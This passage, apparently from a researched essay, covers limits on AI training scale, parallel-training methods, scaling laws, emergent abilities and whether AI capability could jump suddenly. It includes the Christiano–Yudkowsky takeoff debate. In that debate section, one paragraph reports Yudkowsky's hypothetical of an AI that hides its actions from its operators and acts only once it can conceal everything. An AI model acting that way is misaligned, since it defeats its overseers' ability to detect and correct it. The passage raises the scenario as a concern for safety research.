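Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wanted to find the furthest that training could go, so they generally chose favourable assumptions. They assume that chips never fail or slow down, that every expert in a sparse model receives the same number of tokens, and that each token goes to only one expert. Their simplified model also leaves out part of the transformer's attention mechanism, which would require moving more data, and assumes that most communication happens while the chips are calculating.

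The largest possible run also depends on the Chinchilla rule, but many developers train smaller models on more data than the rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. With ten times as many tokens per parameter and the same batch size, the formula makes the largest possible run one-tenth the size. Longer training partly offsets this by raising the critical batch size.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the uncertainty in their estimate at one or two orders of magnitude, because any error in batch size, depth or latency is squared. The utilization limit of 10^28 FLOP also applies only to particular hardware. The next table shows where utilization starts to fall if the network improves.

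| H100 cluster | Dense models | Sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 7 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Latency cut tenfold | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
| Fastest links (NVLink) between all chips | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| Both | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |

Either improvement alone allows training runs for dense models to be 5 to 20 times larger, while both together allow runs more than a thousand times larger. A sudden gain from hardware would therefore require progress on both at once.

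### What limits the largest runs now

In late 2024, 10^28 FLOP was about a hundred times the largest known training run. Training compute was growing 4.2-fold a year, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected runs to reach that level in about three years. If the trend has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 use around 2 × 10^27 FLOP. That is within a factor of ten of the point where utilization starts to fall, and about one ten-thousandth of the latency barrier. The 2026 figure is an extrapolation because developers rarely publish how much compute they use.

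Latency mattered little at the scale of older training runs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a typical multiplication in the training of Falcon-180B, a large open model from 2023, took about a millisecond on one chip, over 200 times the minimum they measured.

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, their utilization and the duration of the run. In its 2024 study of whether training could keep growing until 2030, Epoch AI reported that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At full speed, those chips could have performed about 10^26 FLOP in that time. The run used 4 × 10^25, so utilization was about 40%. Perfect parallelism could therefore have made the run at most 2.5 times as large with the same chips and duration.

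The same study estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow by 2030, for runs of two to nine months.

| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Power across several regions | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
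| Latency | present chips and networks | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chip supply. A run of that size would need about 6 gigawatts, 200 times as much as Llama 3.1's training run. Epoch AI forecasts that the largest runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, and it is uncertain whether suppliers can provide that much.

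Money could become the limit before any of these. The 2024 study mostly left investment decisions aside but acknowledged that growth on this scale depends on whether companies are willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices, so a developer would probably run out of money well before reaching the latency barrier.

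These projections do not directly show what limits the size of training runs in 2026, but companies' purchases offer a clue. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the semiconductor research company SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth over $10 billion to connect its data centres. He thought that Microsoft and OpenAI had worked out how to train across several of them. Google DeepMind also trained its first Gemini model across multiple data centres. Connecting sites to add chips to a run would waste money if the run couldn't use them. The deals therefore suggest that training runs are limited more by the power and chips at any one site than by the difficulty of dividing the work, although the cables also carry other traffic.

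Parallelism still affects how much of the limited supply of chips and power a training run needs. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is ten times the size at which utilization starts to fall on a standard H100 cluster, so it would need more chips and power to make up for the lost utilization. Better networks could prevent most of this loss.

For OpenAI's 2018 argument, this means that doubling the useful batch would not quadruple the largest run today. A company that already uses all of its 100,000 chips efficiently in its largest run would gain nothing there, but its smaller runs would benefit. An experiment that can use only 10,000 chips efficiently would finish in about a tenth of the time if better parallelism let it use all 100,000. The effect on the frontier run would become large only after power, chips and money no longer limited its size.

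### Optimizers that tolerate larger batches

In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph were unsure whether second-order optimizers, which use the curvature of the loss, would ever be practical for the largest runs. If these optimizers became practical, critical batch sizes might rise greatly. Muon, a simple optimizer of this family, treats each matrix of parameters as a unit, unlike Adam and its common variant AdamW. It evens out the update so that parameters move about as far in directions where the gradient is weak as in directions where it is strong.

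*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) compared Muon with AdamW on models of 500 million parameters. The experiments used 13 batch sizes from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, and the number of chips increased from 8 to 128 as the batches grew. On both web text and computer code, Muon reached the same loss as AdamW in less time with the same number of chips, or in the same time with fewer chips.

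Muon kept its advantage over AdamW at large batch sizes. Models of a billion parameters always needed more tokens with AdamW than with Muon to reach a given loss, and the ratio of AdamW's tokens to Muon's stayed constant or rose as batches grew. To reach a loss of 3.2, models of 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters all needed about 2 billion more tokens with AdamW.

This is good evidence that the choice of optimizer affects how far developers can parallelize a run. But the experiments do not give a critical batch size for Muon to put into the latency formula. A constant ratio would cut the number of steps by a fixed proportion, which would raise the barrier once without changing how fast the useful batch grows with data. The largest model was also trained on only 50 billion tokens, fewer than the Chinchilla rule recommends. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) gives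 a theoretical account in which Muon's critical batch size depends on the variance of the gradient, so it could change in larger models if their gradient variance differs.

### Training with little communication

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) is a form of data parallelism in which each copy of the model trains separately for many steps, instead of pooling gradients with the other copies after each step. A second optimizer then updates a shared model using the average change in the copies' parameters, and all the copies continue training from that model.

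In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Charles, Teston and colleagues tested DiLoCo with 30 steps between exchanges. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two copies at the larger size, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training. From these trends they predicted that it would also do better at 4 and 10 billion parameters, and it did, with less than a hundredth of the communication.

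The best batch size was larger under DiLoCo as well. Some of the benefit is unrelated to communication, since even a single copy did better with the second optimizer than without it. But the loss rose with every increase in the number of copies, at every model size for which Charles and colleagues compared them. Each copy also still takes its steps one after another, so DiLoCo can raise the latency barrier only by making larger batches useful.

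Researchers have since combined the two ideas in MuLoCo, which uses Muon inside each copy. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that MuLoCo has a larger critical batch size than standard DiLoCo and works better with many copies. In the paper's own tests with eight copies, MuLoCo improved on DiLoCo by more than 2%.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) addresses chip failures, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed away. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In ordinary training, one failure stops every chip. In the decoupled version, copies of the model train without waiting for each other, and the shared model takes updates from whichever copies are ready.

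In simulations of such a cluster, the decoupled system spent 88% of its time on useful work. Ordinary data parallelism achieved 58% when it could drop the failed chips and continue, and 27% when it could not. A 5-billion-parameter model trained under these conditions averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 69.7 for ordinary training. The method matched ordinary training in models of up to 9 billion parameters. The physical experiments used only thousands of chips, so nobody has yet shown that the result holds on a real cluster of a million chips.

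Decoupling can also save time when spare chips are available. In one experiment, Douillard, Rush and colleagues quadrupled the number of copies for half of the computation, to mimic using spare machines at night, while keeping the total computation the same. The decoupled run took 62% of its normal time, compared with 80% for data parallelism and a theoretical minimum of 50%.

The most important effect may be that a training run could draw on several electricity grids, so its size would no longer be limited by the power available at one site. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, over 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a 10-gigawatt run is technically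 feasible across sites near 23 gas power plants, connected by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. That design uses ordinary data parallelism over very fast links, so low-communication methods would make it easier but are not required.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that spreading a training run over several regions would raise the upper limit that available power sets on its size about sevenfold. Better parallelism can therefore lead to larger runs, but only as fast as companies can build the data centres and connect them.

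### Reinforcement learning

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. The attempts are independent, so thousands of machines can run them at once. The 2018 measurements suggest that large batches of attempts can be useful, since noise scales were higher for the Dota agents than for any other task.

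Within a single attempt, though, a language model normally has to produce tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. On practical tasks, it also has to wait for the results of its actions. If an attempt takes 100,000 tokens and the model produces 50 tokens a second, the attempt takes 33 minutes. If every update waits for a full round of attempts, a 90-day run has time for at most 3,900 updates, however many machines it uses. With tasks that take eight hours, it has time for at most 270. Doubling the number of machines doubles the number of attempts behind each update, which makes the update more accurate but doesn't make it happen sooner.

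Developers can keep the machines busy by updating the model whenever some attempts finish. The longest attempts then come from an outdated version of the model, and the model still can't learn from an eight-hour task until eight hours after the task began.

Splitting the model across more chips can speed up each attempt until latency becomes the limit. With Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures of 100 layers, two multiplications per layer and 9 microseconds per multiplication, each token takes at least 1.8 milliseconds. A model that generates one token at a time would therefore need at least three minutes for the 100,000-token attempt. If the task includes an hour-long software test, running the model on more chips won't shorten the test.

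## Would a gain in training efficiency show up as a sudden rise in capability?

Power, chips and money limit the largest training runs more than parallelism does, so for now better parallel training would mostly speed up smaller runs. If it did make the largest runs bigger, the effect would depend on how a model's capability changes with compute.

### What ten times the compute buys

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources its developers spend on training. Researchers fit it to many runs of different sizes. For training compute C, the simplest version is

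L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−α)

L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however good the model is, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term, the reducible loss, shrinks as a power of compute, and the exponent α is small. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 for small transformers. They compare it with 0.154 in the Chinchilla study, which used different data and split text into tokens differently. With these exponents, ten times the compute removes between 19% and 30% of the reducible loss. For a model with a loss of 2.4, of which 1.9 is irreducible (the value Gundlach and colleagues used), this brings the loss down to between 2.25 and 2.30.

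This formula has no jumps, so a sudden rise in capability requires a sudden increase in compute, a change in the curve, or tasks on which a small fall in loss greatly improves performance.

If a better method let a developer put ten times as much compute into one run, the gain would equal about 17 months of growth at the usual rate, since frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year (ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years). At the slower estimate of 4.2-fold a year, it would equal 19 months. This is a modest discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats jumps of more than about ten years of earlier progress as large and rare (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human breadth of ability). A single advance would have to multiply training compute by about ten million to put it ten years ahead of its trend.

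The 17-month figure also depends on the developer having the chips and money for the larger run, which a gain in parallel efficiency doesn't supply. Even perfect parallelism could have brought Llama 3.1's training run only a 2.5-fold gain, equal to seven months of growth.

Capability also improves through software, meaning better algorithms and data. Researchers multiply training compute by the gain from better software to get effective compute. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter estimates software progress at around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, but describes the evidence as poor. The faster software improves, the sooner the ordinary trend would have matched a one-off tenfold gain.

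| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Time the trend needs for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5× | 17 months |
| 2× | 10× | 12 months |
| 10× | 50× | 7 months |
| 50× | 250× | 5 months |

Tom Davidson uses effective compute in this way in his forecast of the move from 20% to 100% automation, which Open Philanthropy published. He assumes that developers will reach AGI by improving and scaling up present methods, without a new paradigm, so the forecast's smoothness depends partly on that assumption.

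### Hardware waiting to be used

A compute overhang is hardware that developers could use for training but don't, because of some other obstacle. Once they remove that obstacle, the next run can use all the hardware without waiting for more chips. For example, suppose a company owns a million chips, but communication delays prevent any single run from using more than 100,000 of them efficiently. If its engineers remove the delays, the next run can be ten times as large, and a single release would reflect 17 months' worth of growth in compute.

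AI Impacts discusses the related argument that, if humans outdo other apes mainly because their brains are larger, adding hardware to an AI system might bring disproportionate gains. It replies that developers would exploit this easy route to improvement early, and would already be using enormous amounts of hardware by the time they reached any given level of performance. The exception would be if the opportunity to use more hardware itself opened suddenly, but AI Impacts knew of no particular reason to expect this unless a sudden jump in something else had come first.

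A breakthrough in parallel training could be such a reason, and here OpenAI's argument comes closest to predicting a discontinuity. The breakthrough would have to come when parallelism was the binding constraint and plenty of chips were available. But companies rarely buy chips they cannot use, so the other 900,000 chips in the example would be serving customers and running experiments. Moving them to one training run would reduce the company's revenue and slow its research, though it might still do so for a large enough gain.

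The history of parallel training is also evidence against a sudden rise in capability. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), engineers have to work hard just to keep utilization, the share of chips' peak speed that training actually uses, steady as chips get faster and clusters grow. From outside, a company's utilization looks about the same as last year, while its training runs are larger. In the essay's example, a developer at 60% utilization buys more chips, falls to 40% because of new communication problems, and then gets back to 60% through clever programming. Counting that recovery as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, while also counting the extra chips at full value, would count the same improvement twice.

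The fivefold annual growth in training compute therefore already includes steady gains in parallelism. Without them, growth would have fallen below its trend. A jump above the trend would require a much larger gain than usual, and the same chips can contribute only a limited amount because utilization cannot exceed 100%.

Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, come to a similar view of what model research has achieved. They trained models with the published methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 on datasets from each of those years, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. By their measure, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better models had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. But they think model research was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable at all. As runs grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out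 and training becomes too slow, and researchers have kept raising the scale at which these problems occur. The benefit of that work hardly shows up in small experiments.

An overhang can also build up if an outside limit holds training back. If a government capped the size of training runs while companies kept buying chips, lifting the cap would make many more chips available for large training runs than any likely improvement in communication between machines would.

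### Tasks with thresholds

A smooth fall in loss can produce a steep rise in success on a task that needs many correct steps in a row. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
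| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The need to complete many steps in a row cannot by itself turn a modest gain in training efficiency into a sudden rise in capability. For a task of 50 steps, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% lifts full success from about 8% to 61%, and a customer would see a useless system become useful. But that is a large improvement, because the system must make only a fifth as many errors. If the error rate fell in proportion to the reducible loss, a tenfold gain in compute would reduce it from 5% to between 3.5% and 4%, and full success would rise from 8% to between 13% and 17%. Reaching 61% would take at least 30,000 times the compute. These figures are only an illustration, since errors on a particular task may fall much faster than the loss does, and a system that notices its mistakes can correct them.

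Researchers have looked for such thresholds in real models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On simple arithmetic problems, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with around 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

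Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often came from how the tests were scored. Over 92% of the emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model rates the correct multiple-choice option highest. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens it got wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size.

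This critique helps forecasters, who can watch a smooth score rise well before the strict score does. It does less to rule out sudden effects on the world, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong and a program that is 95% correct may not run.

Later work partly restored the case for thresholds. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that models of different sizes performed about equally well on a task once they had the same pretraining loss. On some tasks, they stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, even with continuous scoring. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that training smaller models specifically on a task made the ability appear earlier, which made it possible to predict whether it would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute.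 At the current rate of growth in training compute, that gives about ten months of warning. A tenfold increase in compute from one model to the next would exceed that range.

Developers release models at intervals, and successive generations can differ greatly in training compute. A steep but continuous rise in capability can therefore look like a jump, because no one trained a model with an intermediate amount of compute. A sudden gain in usable compute widens the gap between two generations, so more tasks cross their thresholds from one generation to the next. The average over many tasks will still rise more smoothly than performance on a single task, because the thresholds differ.

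Gradual improvement can cross a threshold in the outside world, as when a steadily improving boat becomes able to reach the next island. AI Impacts responds with an economic argument about guns. Suppose that a gun firing at just over 500 metres per second is worth a hundred times as much as one just below that speed. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend up to almost a hundred times as much to exceed it, so the first such gun would be much better but also far more expensive. Guns might jump in speed without a jump in value for money. AI Impacts calls this argument theoretical and isn't sure how well the evidence supports it. Nuclear weapons fit the argument, since they were a leap in explosive power per kilogram but not clearly in cost-effectiveness.

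The gun argument works only if manufacturers know where the threshold is. Nobody had predicted that GPT-3 would learn arithmetic at 2 × 10^22 FLOP, so no developer could have spent extra to reach that threshold early.

### Improvements that only pay off at large scale

An improvement in training can have the same proportional effect at every scale, or it can help large runs more than small ones. Researchers express the effect as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the new method has a larger scaling exponent, this gain keeps rising with compute.

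Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed known improvements one by one from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements made training less than twice as efficient on their own. Together, including the change from the older LSTM design to the transformer, they made it 7.9 times as efficient at that scale. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

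They then compared how the designs scale. With the irreducible part of the loss subtracted, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 3.4 and 29 times as efficient at 2.5. They extrapolated that its advantage at 2017 compute levels was about 77-fold. By contrast, a transformer with all the later refinements improved with scale at nearly the same rate as one without them.

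The other gain that depends on scale is the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data. It replaced a 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues, which favoured larger models trained on less data. The two rules give similar results in the range that Kaplan's group tested but diverge in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 scales, the transformer improves training efficiency by a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule by another factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements bring their estimated total to 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that total.

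Estimates of annual progress vary widely, partly because they cover different things. The frontier-company figure below is a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | core methods since 2018, apart from the transformer itself | about 1.3× |
| Patel and Han | public methods and data, 2019–2025, small runs | 1.6× |
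| Gundlach and colleagues | pretraining methods, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Amodei | improvements at frontier companies | about 4× |
| Epoch AI essay | all training, including reasoning | about 10× |

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from using more compute on two old ones. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline architecture. A series of ever-larger sparse transformers gains about 63% a year relative to the LSTM but shows no yearly gain relative to an ordinary transformer, because its advantage over the ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two in their model.

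The evidence for this is thin at the scales that matter most. The transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the estimates for 2023 extend the fitted curves by several orders of magnitude. According to the Epoch AI essay, scale matters but probably doesn't explain everything, since capabilities kept improving during a year with little growth in training compute, and better data is the more likely cause of that improvement. However, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that Gundlach and colleagues may understate the effect of scale, because other studies found that the advantage of sparse models also grows with compute. One of those studies estimated a sevenfold advantage for runs of 10^22 FLOP.

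Scale-dependent improvements can produce a jump in capability if they are discovered late. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−α) under the old method and as C^(−β) under the new one. Setting the two losses equal shows that the compute-equivalent gain grows as C^(β/α − 1). If β is 1.25 times α, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.78, so a method that gives a gain of 2 at 10^18 FLOP gives a gain of 200 at 10^26. A field that adopts the method at 10^18 FLOP gets this gain gradually over the years, whereas one that first tries it at 10^26 gets the whole factor of 200 at once, equal to 3.3 years of growth in training compute.

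Small experiments make such delays more likely. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so its benefit was hard to see. It became important as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods harm small models but help large ones, so researchers who tested on small models first would miss them. Conversely, the Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

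Forethought gives a reason to doubt that large gains can stay hidden for long. As runs get bigger, a scale-dependent method becomes easier to notice, because even a poor version of it beats a well-tuned version of the old method. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a clumsy implementation might be a hundred times as efficient as an LSTM. The Chinchilla correction fits this pattern. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the mistake made little difference until training runs became huge, and researchers found it fairly soon after it began to matter. Correcting it gave an estimated 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scales, equal to about ten months of compute growth at the present rate.

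Josephson also reports Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can afford frontier runs. Josephson answers that an experiment on hundreds of modern chips counts as small only at a frontier company. This supports his point that rich companies have an advantage in research, but it also means a long delay is less likely, since those companies routinely experiment at scales where many such gains are visible.

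Better parallel training should shorten the delay further, because it lets developers finish medium-sized experiments sooner and test more ideas at a scale large enough to show whether they work. In this respect, it makes progress smoother.

The transformer itself was partly an advance in parallel training. During training, it processes all the tokens of a passage at once, while an LSTM has to process them one after another. Gundlach and colleagues count only arithmetic operations, so their 77-fold gain leaves out the wall-clock time this saves. They use a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for training compute, at which a 77-fold gain equals about three years of progress. That is a real discontinuity if it arrived all at once, but it is less than a third of the ten years that AI Impacts treats as large, even though the transformer may be the most important single advance in the history of language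 models.

### A new way of training

A new paradigm can change the rate of progress because it gives developers something new to scale. Reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, are the best recent test of this. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a computer can check.

Ho and Berg (2025) estimate that the change from conventional to early reasoning models improved results on mathematics and science tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. The reasoning models also cost considerably more to run, because they generate more text for each answer. The gain equals 17 months of growth in training compute alone, the same figure as before. But the estimate covers only the first reasoning models, on tests that suit them well.

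Later gains came from extending the method. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that for 18 months all the improvement in its models came from post-training (the stages after pretraining) and more compute for reinforcement learning. This is an industry newsletter's account of a company's unpublished methods. If it is correct, capability kept rising for a year and a half even though pretraining, the usual basis for extrapolation, did not advance.

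One reason to expect a steep rise early in any new paradigm is that the new kind of training at first takes up only a small part of a company's compute. The company can expand it tenfold in a few months by moving chips from other work, without waiting for its total compute to grow. This is a small compute overhang, and companies can use it quickly because reinforcement learning spreads well across machines. Once the new method uses a large share of the chips, the overhang is gone, and training with it can grow only as fast as the supply of compute.

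The timing of reasoning models may also have depended on scale. Forethought points out that reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce unless the model sometimes succeeds, and that small models trained this way stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. The method could have become useful only once base models were good enough. Forethought considers the evidence suggestive and knows of no experiment that measures how the gain changes with compute.

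This was arguably not a jump, because the first reasoning models were early, limited versions of a method that companies then scaled up over many months. Competitors also caught up fast. According to the Epoch AI essay, the Chinese developer DeepSeek appeared to match o1 within months, using less training compute. Someone who extrapolated only from pretraining would have been misled by a gain worth 17 months of compute growth and the faster progress that followed, but this is still far from a sudden step in which the dangerous system arrives without any weaker version before it.

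A different paradigm could bring a more sudden rise in capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that when people try to do a particular thing in machine learning, they quickly approach the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow, so progress within one paradigm would be modest apart from growth in compute and data. But it also predicts a future kind of AI that doesn't depend on training data for its abilities and needs very little compute to train. If someone found such a method when hardware was already abundant, refining it would be fast and nothing would limit its scale. The history of language models is weak evidence at most for or against this, because the argument assumes that the new method would differ from them in the respects that kept their progress gradual.

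### Would a slightly worse system come first?

A general dispute about technology underlies these cases. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered the essay passage by passage in a 2021 discussion with Christiano.

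Christiano argues that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on a less capable AI that would still transform the world, and to collect the profits in the meantime. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. AI Impacts relies on the same reasoning when it says that developers exploit cheap improvements early.

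This reasoning holds only if developers are aiming at the ability that matters and investors recognize its value in time. The technology must also work in a partial form, so that there is a slightly worse version to build, and that version must have nearly as much effect on the world as the better one.

Yudkowsky disputes the last of these most directly, arguing that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights doesn't necessarily have 95% of the ability, let alone 95% of the impact. He asks where to find the company that had 95% of Amazon's ideas and now has a tenth of its market value, or the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but none that flew only slightly less well. He grants that an earlier system will always exist in some sense, but says it may come only days or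 hours before the decisive one, and may not be the result that persuades a board to spend $100 million on scaling up.

He also expects thresholds in how an AI system would behave. If a system could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators and wanted to avoid being caught, it would do nothing suspicious. Once it could hide everything, it would have a reason to act, so a gain of five percentage points in this ability would change its behaviour completely. This matters for safety research even if every measured capability rises smoothly, because tests of the earlier system would not reveal what the later one does.

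Human evolution is the main example on both sides. Chimpanzees have brains built much like human ones, but they have nothing close to a space programme. Christiano and AI Impacts reply that evolution never selected for the ability to develop technology. The traits it did select for changed continuously, and ability in other areas could leap as a side effect. They argue that developers who aim at usefulness from the start should get it gradually. Yudkowsky accepts this difference but thinks the important fact is that evolution made few genetic changes between apes and humans. He concludes that designs must exist in which a small change opens up a wide range of abilities at once, and that AI developers could come across one too.

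Christiano's side explains why the one clear natural example might not repeat itself, and Yudkowsky's shows that nothing rules out a repeat. Neither side estimates how likely a repeat is. Yudkowsky's position also requires that such a design exist, that its simpler versions have little commercial value (otherwise developers would already have built them), and that it remain undiscovered until enough hardware exists to scale it quickly. He also proposes that capability could rise suddenly through AI systems improving themselves, which doesn't depend on any jump in training efficiency.

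In a later exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a system that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames. He thought that the result, if the claim was true, would refute Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. It was a striking result in an area where DeepMind had invested heavily. Learning from fewer frames saves data, but it saves computation only if the system doesn't do correspondingly more work on each frame. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much capability a given training budget would produce.

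Research on language models supports part of each position. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they measured, on a logarithmic scale, to a single design change, the kind of decisive insight Yudkowsky expects. But the benefit of that design grew over several years as developers trained larger models, and weaker versions were useful throughout, as Christiano would expect.

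Parallel training fits Christiano's conditions well. Its value is obvious, companies can measure it directly, and engineers can sell or use every partial improvement. They will therefore probably find most gains early and in small steps, which is consistent with the steady utilization of the past several years. A breakthrough large enough to cause a jump would have to go undiscovered, despite this effort, until companies had accumulated a large stock of chips.

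In Yudkowsky's scenario, parallelism matters more as a way to exploit some other discovery. He imagines a team that puts together the pieces of general intelligence and then makes the system a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many chips. At today's rate of growth, a hundredfold increase takes almost three years. A company that already owned the chips and could spread the new system across all of them could do it in the time the training run takes. AI Impacts similarly thinks that copying finished AI systems could amplify a discontinuity but could hardly create one.

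## How often has progress jumped ahead of its trend, in technology and in AI?

Arguments about thresholds and missing insights show that a sudden rise in capability is possible, but not how often such rises happen. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) tries to count sudden jumps in progress across the history of technology. The research group wanted a base rate for AI before considering what might make AI different.

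### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers began with inventions that people describe as sudden leaps, such as the cotton gin, and looked for historical data on a related measure, such as the weight of cotton one person could gin in a day. They then decided how the measure had been growing, either in a straight line or by a constant percentage, and compared each new record with the value that the trend predicted. For a straight line, the calculation is

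jump in years = (new record − old record) / yearly gain − years since the old record

In an example from AI Impacts, a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and an invention has now taken it to 800. At the earlier rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump is 95 years. Jumps of 10 to 100 years count as moderate, and longer ones as large. A jump is robust if the earlier trend was so clear that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point, which is a matter of judgement.

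The first transatlantic telegraph cable shows how very large figures for jumps in progress arise. Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. That year a cable worked for about a month before it failed. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the cable carried 98 words in 16 hours, or about six words an hour, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. This implies that the crossing took about nine and a half days. AI Impacts measured the speed of a 140-character message, which is roughly 25 words and would have taken the cable about four hours. On these rounded figures, the cable was about 55 times as fast as a ship for a message of that length.

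AI Impacts puts this jump at 2,085 years, which on a straight-line trend implies that ships had been gaining about 2.6% of their 1858 speed each year. If their speed had instead compounded at 2.6% a year, they would have become 55 times as fast in about 160 years. The choice of curve therefore changes the size of the jump more than tenfold, although the jump is large either way. The length of the message matters even more, because there was no jump for a message of 1,400 words.

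Jumps in the performance of chess programs have been much smaller. AI Impacts found that in 2007 the best rating on a long-running Swedish list rose by a bit over five years' worth of progress at once, which is too little to count even as a moderate jump. It found no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018.

### What the 38 trends contain

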